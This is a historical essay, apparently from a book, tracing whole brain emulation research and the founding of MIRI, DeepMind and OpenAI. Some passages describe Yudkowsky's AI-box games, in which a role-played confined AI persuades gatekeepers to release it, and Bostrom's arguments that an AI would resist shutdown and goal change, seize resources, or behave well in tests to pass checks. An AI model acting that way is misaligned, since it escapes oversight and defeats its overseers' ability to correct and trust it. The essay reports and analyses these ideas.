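The older speculation led most clearly to organised research in brain emulation. On 26 and 27 May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Nick Bostrom had founded two years earlier, held a workshop on the subject. The workshop announcement, Oxford Martin School's *Workshop*, described emulation as a formidable engineering problem with a well-defined goal. Most of the dozen or so attendees scanned or modelled brains for a living, but Ralph Merkle and Robin Hanson, who had both written on uploading for *Extropy*, also took part.

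*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) is a long technical report. Its history section runs from Bernal and Clarke to Merkle's 1989 report, Moravec's *Mind Children* and Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads, and credits Moravec with the first popular account of how emulation might technically work. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is one of many in a table. The report also adopts a rule from Nick Szabo, another *Extropy* contributor, that anyone proposing a technology that does not exist should list the untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them.

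Sandberg and Bostrom dropped Moravec's best-known idea, that a living brain could be replaced piece by piece. This would require scanning the brain as it changed while connecting machinery to it at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre. They reasoned that anyone with such tools could more easily scan a brain by taking it apart. They therefore expected the first emulations to come from preserved brains, as George Martin had proposed. They left aside whether the patient would survive as the program and whether the program would be conscious.

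They also gave a stricter meaning to "emulation". Suppose a system is in state x at time t, receives input I, moves to its next state by a rule f, and produces output O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model simulates a system if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs, even if it produces them by a different process. It emulates the system only if it moves between states by the same rule as the system, apart from a relabelling of the states.

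This distinction counts against Moravec's other method, in which a portable computer learns to imitate its wearer. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a brain has at least 10^14 adjustable connection strengths, spread over an enormous number of possible connections. A recording of everything a person saw, heard and did in a lifetime would contain less than 2 × 10^14 bits, which they thought was far too little to determine all the details of the brain that produced the behaviour.

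### Levels of detail and computing estimates

The roadmap's most important assumption is scale separation, which means that the brain can be modelled at some level of detail without modelling everything below that level. A computer emulator can reproduce an old games console by tracking its stored bits, without modelling the electric current in every wire, because small variations in the current do not change the bits. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones accurately while ignoring the small. If the brain is like the fluid at every level of detail, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

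*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* listed eleven possible levels of detail for emulating a brain, from large functional modules down to quantum effects, because nobody knew which level would be needed. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants chose a level from 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would need the states and positions of protein complexes. Levels 4 to 6 would require images in which each point covers about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres.

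For each level the authors multiplied the number of things to track by the work of updating them. At level 5 the brain has about 10^15 compartments, which are short sections of neurons. Each needs about 1,000 calculations per step, and there are 10,000 steps in a second:

10^15 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10^22 calculations a second

They then estimated when a $1 million computer would be fast enough. For the earlier year in each pair, they assumed that calculations would keep getting ten times cheaper every 3.7 years, as on supercomputers, and for the later year, every 6.4 years, as on ordinary machines.

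| Level | What the model tracks | Calculations a second | Memory in terabytes | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons, state of each connection | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels inside neurons | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Chemical concentrations as well | 10^25 | 1 million | 2044 or 2087 |
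| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2111 or 2201 |

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second is lower than the speed in every row of the table. A computer that just met his standard for human equivalence would be 10,000 times too slow for level 4 and 100 million times too slow for level 5. The level 4 figure may be too low, because its listed factors (10^15 connections, 10 calculations and 1,000 steps) multiply to 10^19.

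Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. This assumes either the faster trend or a very large budget. On the slower trend, a powerful enough computer would cost $1 billion in 2049 and $1 million in 2068.

The price of computing has fallen at a rate between the two trends. In 2022, $1 million spent on good consumer graphics cards bought about 4 × 10^16 calculations a second. That was a twenty-fifth of the level 4 figure, which the optimistic trend had predicted for 2019, but about fifty times what the slower trend implied. These dates are for hardware and don't predict when anyone will have a scanned human brain to run on it.

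### Who paid

Nobody funded an emulation programme in 2007. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute started with money from James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing who endowed the Oxford school that housed it, and its first large project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. It had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to bring in money. Sandberg held a James Martin Research Fellowship, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's profile page, *Anders Sandberg*.

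In the Overcoming Bias post *Scientists as Parrots*, Hanson wrote that the scientists were excited about emulating whole brains, eventually human ones, but worried about their grants when somebody suggested a joint statement on how soon this might be feasible. They usually described the work to funding agencies in other terms, and expected the agencies to react badly to the phrase "whole brain emulation". One of the organisers replied that some participants had hoped the larger goal would attract money, while others had feared it would put funders off.

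This evidence complicates the claim that the speculation drove the research. Some neuroscientists seem to have been privately interested in emulation, which may have affected the problems they chose, but the idea also seems to have been a liability with funders. The organiser added that the workshop was not meant to promote the field, but Sandberg's history of the institute calls it a "field building exercise", which is probably what it became.

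The Brain Preservation Foundation, whose president, Kenneth Hayworth, took part in the workshop, offered a prize for preserving a whole mammal brain well enough for an electron microscope to trace its connections. In 2018 it awarded $80,000 for a preserved pig's brain to a team that included Robert McIntyre. McIntyre had by then founded a company, Nectome, which proposed to preserve terminally ill people by a method it described as "100 percent fatal", pumping chemicals through their arteries while they were still alive.

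Nectome also had a $960,000 grant from the National Institute of Mental Health, so some public money reached a company that hoped to preserve people for uploading. But neuroscientists need well-preserved brains for mapping whether or not anyone wants to be uploaded. The prize-winning work showed that the fine structure of a large brain can survive preservation, but not that this structure contains everything a memory depends on. Nobody has yet read a memory from a preserved mammal brain.

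### Projects with other origins

Far more money went to brain simulation and mapping projects that came from outside this tradition. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who had spent years recording from neurons in slices of rat brain, started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to build a detailed model of that tissue on an IBM supercomputer. Sandberg and Bostrom list an early result, a model of 10,000 neurons with about 100 million connections, in their roadmap's survey of simulations, so the documented borrowing is theirs from Markram.

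Markram made promises that Moravec might have made. In 2009 he said that engineers could build a detailed, functional artificial human brain within ten years. In 2013 he became director of the Human Brain Project, a European programme with a planned budget of about a billion euros. Less than two years later, reviewers found that it had been badly managed and had promised too much, and Markram had to step down. By the end of 2019, no one had built an artificial brain. A funding body had accepted an extravagant forecast about the brain, but the forecast came from a laboratory neuroscientist and had medical aims, which makes it harder to argue that public money went to such projects only because of transhumanist books.

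The large maps of brain wiring also had ordinary sponsors. The US intelligence agencies' research office paid for a map of part of a mouse's visual cortex, hoping to improve machine learning. The National Institutes of Health helped pay for the fruit fly map. Anyone who wants to emulate brains can use these maps, but the maps would very likely exist even if *Mind Children* had never been written.

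### How far emulation has come

The best recent survey is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which the Fieldcrest Foundation funded. It covers mapping a brain's structure, recording its activity, and running a model of it. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the aims of brain emulation.

Mapping has advanced furthest. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The map of a female fly's brain has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent of the brain, and has about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the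 brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

The cost of mapping neurons has fallen from about $16,500 each for the first worm map to about $100 each in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human's 86 billion would cost more than $8 trillion. Mammal neurons are larger and more tangled, so the cost would be higher unless methods improve. The images of a human brain would take up more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, before compression.

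A wiring diagram does not show how strongly each neuron affects the next or which chemical signals it responds to. To learn this, researchers need to record neurons at work, and the survey's assessment of that effort is less optimistic. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best results are about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and half the nervous system in the worm. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent. Most of these recordings use a fluorescent dye or protein that responds to calcium and capture one to thirty images a second, while a single pulse lasts about a millisecond.

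Mapping is done on dead tissue, so it can take as long as necessary, but recording has to be done in a living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult. They propose learning the rules by which structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, then using them to infer the behaviour of mammal neurons from their structure. It is unknown whether rules learned in a fly will apply to a mouse.

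The best example of a working model is the fruit fly brain. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the survey, led a team that simulated the whole adult brain using its real wiring. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold, a level of detail that roughly matches level 4 of the Oxford roadmap. The model correctly predicted the roles of neurons involved in feeding and grooming. It didn't learn or include the slower chemical signals that change a fly's state, such as hunger, so it is far from being a particular fly with its own memories.

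Some groups have used large clusters of processors to run simulations that approach the size of a human brain. These show that computers can handle that many simple units. But nobody has mapped a human brain, so the units can't have a real person's connections, and the simulations are no closer to uploading anybody than a much smaller model would be.

Sandberg and Bostrom had expected computing power and money for scanning to be the main obstacles. Processing power now looks like less of a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a whole mouse brain needs about 10^14 calculations a second, which one modern processor can supply. But the model also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the largest such processor has 288 gigabytes. It therefore has to run on several processors, and moving data between them slows it down. The bigger problem is a lack of measurements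 to put into the models.

Researchers published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986. According to the 2008 roadmap, researchers could start trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. By 2025, models of the worm could reproduce some of its basic movements, but when Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models on ten measures, no model of any animal did well on all of them.

The reasons for pursuing emulation have changed too. In 2007 the organisers wanted to estimate how long it might take. Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in the 1980s, asked at its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* whether researchers could speed it up, and whether there were strategic or ethical reasons not to. Sandberg chaired the meeting with Allison Duettmann, and McIntyre gave a talk on the risks of advanced AI and the opportunities for emulation. The institute's *2023 WBE Workshop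 Report* (2023) includes a section on development grants. Some supporters now hope that an AI modelled on a human brain would be easier to align with human values. A group at Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, is updating the 2008 roadmap.

AI has become the most useful tool in brain mapping because machine-learning programs now do most of the tracing of neurons through brain images. The 2008 roadmap listed AI as a technology that might overtake brain emulation, and language models have since done so.

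## From institutes to AI companies

Brain emulation remained a small research field, but people founded organisations devoted to superintelligence. In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and two fellow enthusiasts, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded a charity to hasten its arrival. Ten years later, people who knew that charity founded a company to build human-level AI, and by 2025 some of the world's richest companies had named superintelligence as their goal. Most of the people involved knew one another and wrote a great deal online, so readers can check many of the connections.

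### The Singularity Institute changes its purpose

Yudkowsky was twenty and had never attended college. On 1 January 2000 he sent a document, "The Plan to Singularity", to the Extropians' mailing list and two similar ones, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That summer he and the Atkinses founded a charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

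He hurried because of a moral argument that he later rejected. He had thought that somebody should build a superintelligence whether or not some things really are right or wrong. If some are, it would be clever enough to find out which, and if none are, a world in which it killed everybody would be no worse than the present one. The first half of this argument fails because a machine could work out what is right without wanting to act on it, just as a historian can work out what the Aztecs valued without sharing those values.

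Yudkowsky had seen part of the problem within a year. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) separated the task of building a greater-than-human mind from the question of whether that mind would benefit the world, and described a design meant to make it benevolent. But he still intended to build it soon. In July 2001 the institute launched Flare, a programming language for the purpose, and cancelled it in 2003.

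The larger change came in late 2002, when Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled that he had accepted the need for a friendly AI without believing that he could fail to make one, and compared himself to a teenager who knows that cars crash but does not wear a seat belt. He decided to stop and say that he was not ready to write code, though he thought this admission greatly lowered a person's status among those hoping to build intelligent machines.

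On its tax forms from 2000 onwards, the institute gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". American charities file the form for a year after that year has ended, so the wording for 2000 probably dates from 2001, when Yudkowsky was writing about friendliness. It therefore need not mean that the institute worried about safety from the start, which would contradict its history. The forms also show that the institute hoped to build the machine itself until 2013, when its stated purpose became ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and building one became something it might do "as necessary".

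In 2002 Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's argument that a confined superintelligence would talk its way out. He played the machine in a typed conversation, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who could win simply by refusing to release it. The gatekeepers in March and July both let him out, and so did a third in 2005. He did not publish the conversations, and he later said that he had lost two other games. The results show that one person can sometimes talk another out of a firm resolution. They are weak evidence of how well a competent organisation could guard a real machine, because a volunteer in a game loses almost nothing by giving in.

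### The Summits and Peter Thiel's money

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December Peter Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, agreed to match up to $100,000 in donations to it. He joined its board of advisers in February 2006, and he and his foundation continued to donate until 2015.

Thiel's donations are hard evidence of his support, but they do not show which part of the institute's work he believed in. According to the introduction to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a collection of his remarks, he also paid for anti-ageing research and for seasteading, or founding settlements at sea. He evidently liked ambitious projects that other donors ignored. The sums he gave the institute were also small for a man of his wealth. His first matching gift was less than the $118,803 that two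 former employees stole from the institute in 2009.

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford in May 2006, and the institute held one every year until 2012. Intel's chief technology officer gave his talk on the countdown to the Singularity at the 2008 meeting in San Jose. The Summits brought together advocates such as Kurzweil, who was also a director of the institute, and scientists working on gene therapy or robot cars, so business people could hear about superintelligence at the same event as working scientists.

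Uploading was still discussed at the 2009 Summit in New York. Playboy's *The Singularity* (2010) reports that David Chalmers recommended gradual replacement there, then considered people who die before it is available. He argued that we lose consciousness every night and that each waking is a little like the start of a new person. If that is good enough for ordinary survival, he said, rebuilding a dead person from records should be good enough too. The comparison leaves out that a sleeping brain keeps working and that the same brain wakes up. The reporter later visited researchers working on the technologies that Kurzweil relied on, and none of them took Kurzweil's full vision seriously.

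Yudkowsky did not share that vision either. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan recalled that a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky had gone badly because Horgan assumed he was a disciple of Kurzweil. The mathematician John Baez explained on his UC Riverside pages that Kurzweil predicted a date, while Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value unless the first self-improving machine was friendly. Yudkowsky's readers therefore had a problem to solve before the machine arrived, while those who accepted Kurzweil's curves could wait for 2045.

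The two outlooks separated in December 2012, when Singularity University acquired the Summit. One of the institute's supporters said the event had always been off-topic for it. A few weeks later the institute took its present name, and that spring it announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of friendly AI, a programme that did not include uploading.

Outsiders had begun to notice. The 2009 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook, mentioned friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky. But in May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the institute. One of his objections was that Yudkowsky's scenarios assumed an agent that acts by itself, while engineers could instead build AI as a tool that shows its answer to a person, as a map service suggests a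 route without driving the car. The objection was reasonable, but it overlooked that customers will often pay more for a program that does a job than for one that explains how to do it. Karnofsky later changed his mind about the danger, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation he went on to lead, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

He had discussed the institute by telephone in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype. Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, had just matched $125,000 of donations to the institute. Timelines notes that Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, was on the initial call. The call shows only that Amodei knew of the institute's arguments early, and he may have met them elsewhere.

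### Singularity University

In 2009, Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who ran the X Prize competitions for spaceflight and other feats, opened Singularity University as a separate home for Kurzweil's optimism. It was based in the research park at NASA's Ames centre in California, and Google was among its backers. Geraci reports that more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first nine-week course, and that the teachers used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. Executives could take a ten-day version, which Diamandis promised would help them spot technologies that might transform their industries within five to ten years.

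Geraci regarded Singularity University as the most dramatic proof yet of how powerful these ideas had become. The number of applicants shows demand, though probably for several things at once. The courses covered ten fields, including energy, finance and law, and a manager could attend to learn about the falling price of sensors without believing in immortality. NASA's involvement was not an endorsement either, since it leases space in its research park to many private tenants. Singularity University turned a forecast about the end of the human era into business planning advice that looked at most ten years ahead. It did not continue the Singularity Summit in its original form, and some of the Summit's character passed to the conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good.

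### Shane Legg's route to DeepMind

Shane Legg, a New Zealander trained in mathematics and computing, read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in about 2001. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the book had convinced him that computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for some decades. He concluded that this growth would make it more profitable to find learning methods that could use more computing power and data, and that better methods would attract more investment in both. He expected that in the 2020s it would be possible to train a program on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and that large advances would come at about that time.

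Legg kept Kurzweil's curves but rejected his preferred method, copying the brain's design from scans. Legg's reasoning didn't depend on scanning, so it left out uploading too. He said that Kurzweil's book formed his forecast, which is good evidence of influence. But he said this more than twenty years later, when his prediction was looking well judged, and that may have made him remember the influence as clearer than it was.

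His doctoral thesis tried to make superintelligence a respectable subject. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, described the topic as almost taboo among researchers, who assured the public that the cleverest computer was perhaps as smart as an ant. He wanted to show that science could study it, even if only in theory for now. To do so he needed a definition of intelligence that did not refer to people, and he proposed a measure that adds up how well an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, performs in every environment a computer could simulate:

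Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment, such as a maze, a game or a stock market. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, which never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments get more weight: one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. The sum Υ is the agent's intelligence. Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, devised AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, favours the simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it because it would need infinite computing power.

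The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, a flaw in the measure that Legg still considers unresolved. In a language with a one-bit command for chess, chess would outweigh almost everything else, and a chess machine would count as very intelligent. The mathematics does not determine which language to use. Legg told Patel that the most natural solution is to choose one that favours the environments people live in. He now defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically do. His theory began with a perfect mind, but this definition compares machines with people, as Moravec did at the start.

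In his last chapter, Legg set the mathematics aside and argued that the human brain cannot be the most powerful possible intelligence. Nerve fibres are about a micrometre wide and carry signals at up to 75 metres a second. The wires on a chip were twenty times thinner and carried signals four million times as fast. A machine could also be as large as a building. Legg conceded that designing such a machine might still be beyond us. His comparison shows that an intelligence greater than the brain's is possible, but not how to organise faster hardware to produce one.

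Three months after the university accepted his thesis, Legg joined the debate in the comments on Yudkowsky's account of his own folly. He doubted that anyone could solve friendliness without a concrete design for a machine, and he thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. Anyone who tried to solve friendliness first would therefore probably lose the race. Another commenter answered that finishing sooner was pointless unless the plan led to a good outcome. Among people who fear superintelligence, this is still the main disagreement between those who refuse to build it and those who build it anyway. Legg's side describes research more accurately, because abstract safety work often misses what matters in real systems. But every competitor can make the same argument for speed, and if all of them accept it, nobody has time for the safety work that was supposed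 to justify it.

He remained afraid of superintelligent machines. While he was a researcher at University College London, he gave a public talk called *Machine Super Intelligence*. The outline on Upcoming ended with the question of whether building such a machine is a good idea. In 2011 he told an interviewer on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts, that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

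At the same institute in London, Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who was studying memory and imagination in the brain. In August 2010 both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. According to *Genius Makers* (2021), by the journalist Cade Metz, they then went to a party at Thiel's house, where Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Hassabis talked to him about chess before mentioning a company. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, later invested about £1.4 million, and Hassabis and Legg started DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family.

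Two accounts, both drawn from Sebastian Mallaby, differ on how far Thiel was responsible for the investment, though both can be true. A *Book review* on LessWrong of Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, says that Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was plainly contrarian, and stopped investing by late 2012 because the company had become expensive and mainstream. In a podcast interview summarised in Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), Mallaby credits Luke Nosek, Thiel's partner at the firm, and says that Thiel's contribution was to let his partners make unlikely bets. In either case, the founders reached their investors through the Summit, which makes this the best-documented step from the institute to the industry.

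DeepMind, which Legg calls the first AGI company, was the first to succeed on a large scale, but other companies had pursued the same aim before it. In 2008 Yudkowsky complained about people in the field who had already raised venture capital and promised returns in five years. Around 2000 Legg had worked for one such firm, Webmind in New York, under Ben Goertzel, whom the Singularity Institute later made its director of research. Goertzel credits Legg with suggesting the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to him. Unlike those earlier firms, DeepMind had a method that worked, training neural networks by reward, and enough money to scale it up.

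DeepMind said little in public about superintelligence at first, and it found it hard to hire safety researchers. Legg recalled that the first, in about 2013, agreed only to part-time work because he feared that leaving other research would harm his career. Asked whether the company had done more for AI safety or for the power of AI, Legg said that it had probably sped things up a bit, though much of it would have happened before long anyway. His forecast for human-level AI hardly changed between 2011 and 2023. In a 2011 blog post he gave a mean date of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025, and in 2023 he gave a 50 per cent chance by 2028. The 2011 forecast implied better than even odds by 2028, because the median of the skewed distribution he used falls before its mean.

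### Google hires Kurzweil and buys DeepMind

Google appointed Kurzweil a director of engineering in December 2012. By his own account, he had shown Google co-founder Larry Page an early copy of *How to Create a Mind* and described a company he wanted to start based on its ideas, and Page told him to do the work at Google instead. Kurzweil's job was to help computers understand language. One result was a version of Gmail's feature that suggests short replies.

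Kurzweil's appointment shows that Page respected him, but Kurzweil's theory that the brain's outer layer consists of hundreds of millions of pattern recognisers did not become the basis of Google's AI. Google had already begun its own large project on neural networks in 2011, and in March 2013 it bought a tiny company belonging to Geoffrey Hinton, Moravec's former colleague, whose method transformed the field. Newspapers treated the appointment as the moment when the Singularity took over Google.

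Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported $400 million or more, mattered far more. DeepMind's founders had struggled to raise enough money to stay independent. They asked for a board to oversee the ethics of their work, and Google agreed. A small charity's fear about AI had now influenced the terms of a large corporate purchase, although the board had little visible effect.

### Oxford and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

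Nick Bostrom was working on superintelligence before he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. His paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The paper largely followed Moravec's approach. Bostrom compared Moravec's estimate that the brain performs 10^14 operations a second with his own estimate of 10^17, based on a count of synapses, and argued that machines would reach superintelligence within the first third of the 21st century.

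By the time he published *Superintelligence* (2014), the emphasis had moved from when to what would happen next. Yudkowsky had contributed two chapters, written in 2005, to a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, so some of the argument had travelled from the institute to Oxford in print. Bostrom made it systematic. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might want nothing except to make as many paper clips as possible.
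2. Almost any final goal gives a machine the same intermediate ones. It will achieve more if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gains resources.
3. If machines improve quickly once they reach human level, the first project to succeed may become too powerful for anyone to oppose.
4. A machine with a slightly wrong goal would then use the world's resources for it, people included.
5. So its makers must solve the problem of controlling it before they build it.

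For the third step, Bostrom used an equation in which the speed at which a system's intelligence rises equals the skilled effort applied to improving it, divided by its resistance to improvement. When the system supplies most of the effort itself, that effort grows as the system gets smarter. If resistance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance rises faster than effort, progress slows down, a possibility that Good's argument had left out. But nobody has a unit for intelligence or a way to measure the resistance, so Bostrom's view that a quick rise was more likely than a slow one rested on judgement.

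The first step rules out Yudkowsky's early hope that a clever enough machine would be good. But it shows only that a mind could care about nothing except paper clips, not that such a mind is likely, and engineers do not pick goals at random. In 2023 Legg thought that they should teach a system human ethics, specify which principles it must follow and have people check its reasoning. Like Vinge, he thought that locking up a very capable machine would probably fail. When Patel asked how anyone could be sure that the system would follow the chosen principles, and not merely understand them, Legg proposed more checking. Bostrom had already argued that a machine that understood its position might behave well while it was weak in order to pass such checks. This is a real difficulty, though it also makes his argument hard to refute, because good behaviour in tests no longer counts for much.

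In the book, Bostrom treated uploading as one of several routes to superintelligence. He expected AI to get there first, and he did not think whole brain emulation could produce human-level minds within about fifteen years. He also doubted that hurrying it would help, because partial brain research might let someone build a machine that used the brain's methods without copying any particular person's brain. He thought its makers might understand and control such a machine less well than either an emulation or an ordinary AI. Uploading, which Moravec had offered as a way for people to keep up with machines, had become a question of which technologies to develop and in what order.

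The Future of Humanity Institute had a few dozen researchers at its largest. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and the university closed it in April 2024. By then its vocabulary was common in AI companies.

### Musk, OpenAI and Neuralink

On 2 August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". This is the best-known endorsement of the book, but Musk was already worried about AI. He had invested in DeepMind, and that June, before the book came out, he told CNBC that he had put money into AI companies to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology. He also said his alarm began with conversations with Hassabis and a quarrel with Page over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Bostrom gave him a detailed argument for that fear. In January 2015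 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, some of which funded work at Oxford.

The book's effect on Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, is easier to document. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December the two men announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory they would co-chair. Its backers, including Thiel, had pledged $1 billion.

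Musk and Altman later fell out and now give different accounts of OpenAI's founding. Musk, who left the board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024, says that he started it as an open, charitable counterweight to Google and that Altman betrayed it. OpenAI replied by publishing emails to show that Musk had agreed it needed a profit-making arm and had wanted control. It also said that he had given less than $45 million, far below what he and the others had promised. The lawsuit gave both sides reasons to select their evidence, so the email of May 2015 is better evidence than anything they have said since. Its reasoning is close to Legg's in 2008, with Google as the careless rival.

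In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, had read an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who warned that publishing everything would help a reckless group if machines improved suddenly. In another of the emails, Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to success, and that the "open" in its name meant sharing the benefits. Musk agreed. Bostrom's third step, the sudden rise in machine ability, had become a reason for secrecy, which also suits a company with competitors. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who by then wanted the whole field to stop, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had probably done more than anyone to speed up AGI.

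Musk's other answer was Neuralink, which he founded in 2016 to connect brains to computers through fine threads inserted in the cortex. He said that people needed a kind of symbiosis with AI to avoid being left behind, and that they were held back by how slowly they type. This resembles Vinge's Intelligence Amplification and, more distantly, Moravec's reason for the surgery. At a demonstration in August 2020, Musk went further and said that people might one day save their memories and load them into a new body or a robot. But Neuralink's work has been medical. Its first patient, a man paralysed below the shoulders, received an implant in January 2024 and used it to move a cursor and play chess.

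Uploading therefore survived more as a private hope than as a funded goal. Altman joined the waiting list of Nectome, the company that proposed to preserve dying people's brains, which required a refundable deposit of $10,000. He told *MIT Technology Review* in 2018 that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud. OpenAI's charter, published a few weeks later, does not mention uploading.

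### A term in official use

OpenAI's charter defined its goal as AGI, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, Altman, Sutskever and their colleague Greg Brockman published a statement on the governance of superintelligence. They wrote that AI could conceivably surpass experts in most fields within ten years. In July the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team that would work out how to control such systems. The team broke up in May 2024, when its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike complained that safety had come second to products.

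A month later Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company's only intended product is superintelligence, and the first line of its website is "Superintelligence is within reach". *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes that line and complains that Sutskever predicts superhuman AI within five to twenty years while admitting that the field needs more research into how to build it. The complaint is fair as a criticism of the website. But an investor only has to think the claim likely enough to justify the price, and Sutskever had been right about neural networks when most of his profession was wrong.

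Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and soon hired Gross away from Sutskever's company. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight and promised everyone a "personal" one that would know them well and help them reach their goals, probably through a pair of glasses. In November, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Bostrom had used the word for a mind that might leave its makers powerless, but Zuckerberg used it in his letter for something closer to a very good assistant. The word could cover both because there is no agreed test for superintelligence. The condition companies most often leave out is Bostrom's requirement that the machine surpass people in virtually every field.

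In 2000, MIRI wanted to hurry the arrival of superintelligence. It now holds that extinction is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until somebody solves the problem of giving such a machine humane goals. It has become one of the most determined opponents of the AI companies that read its work.

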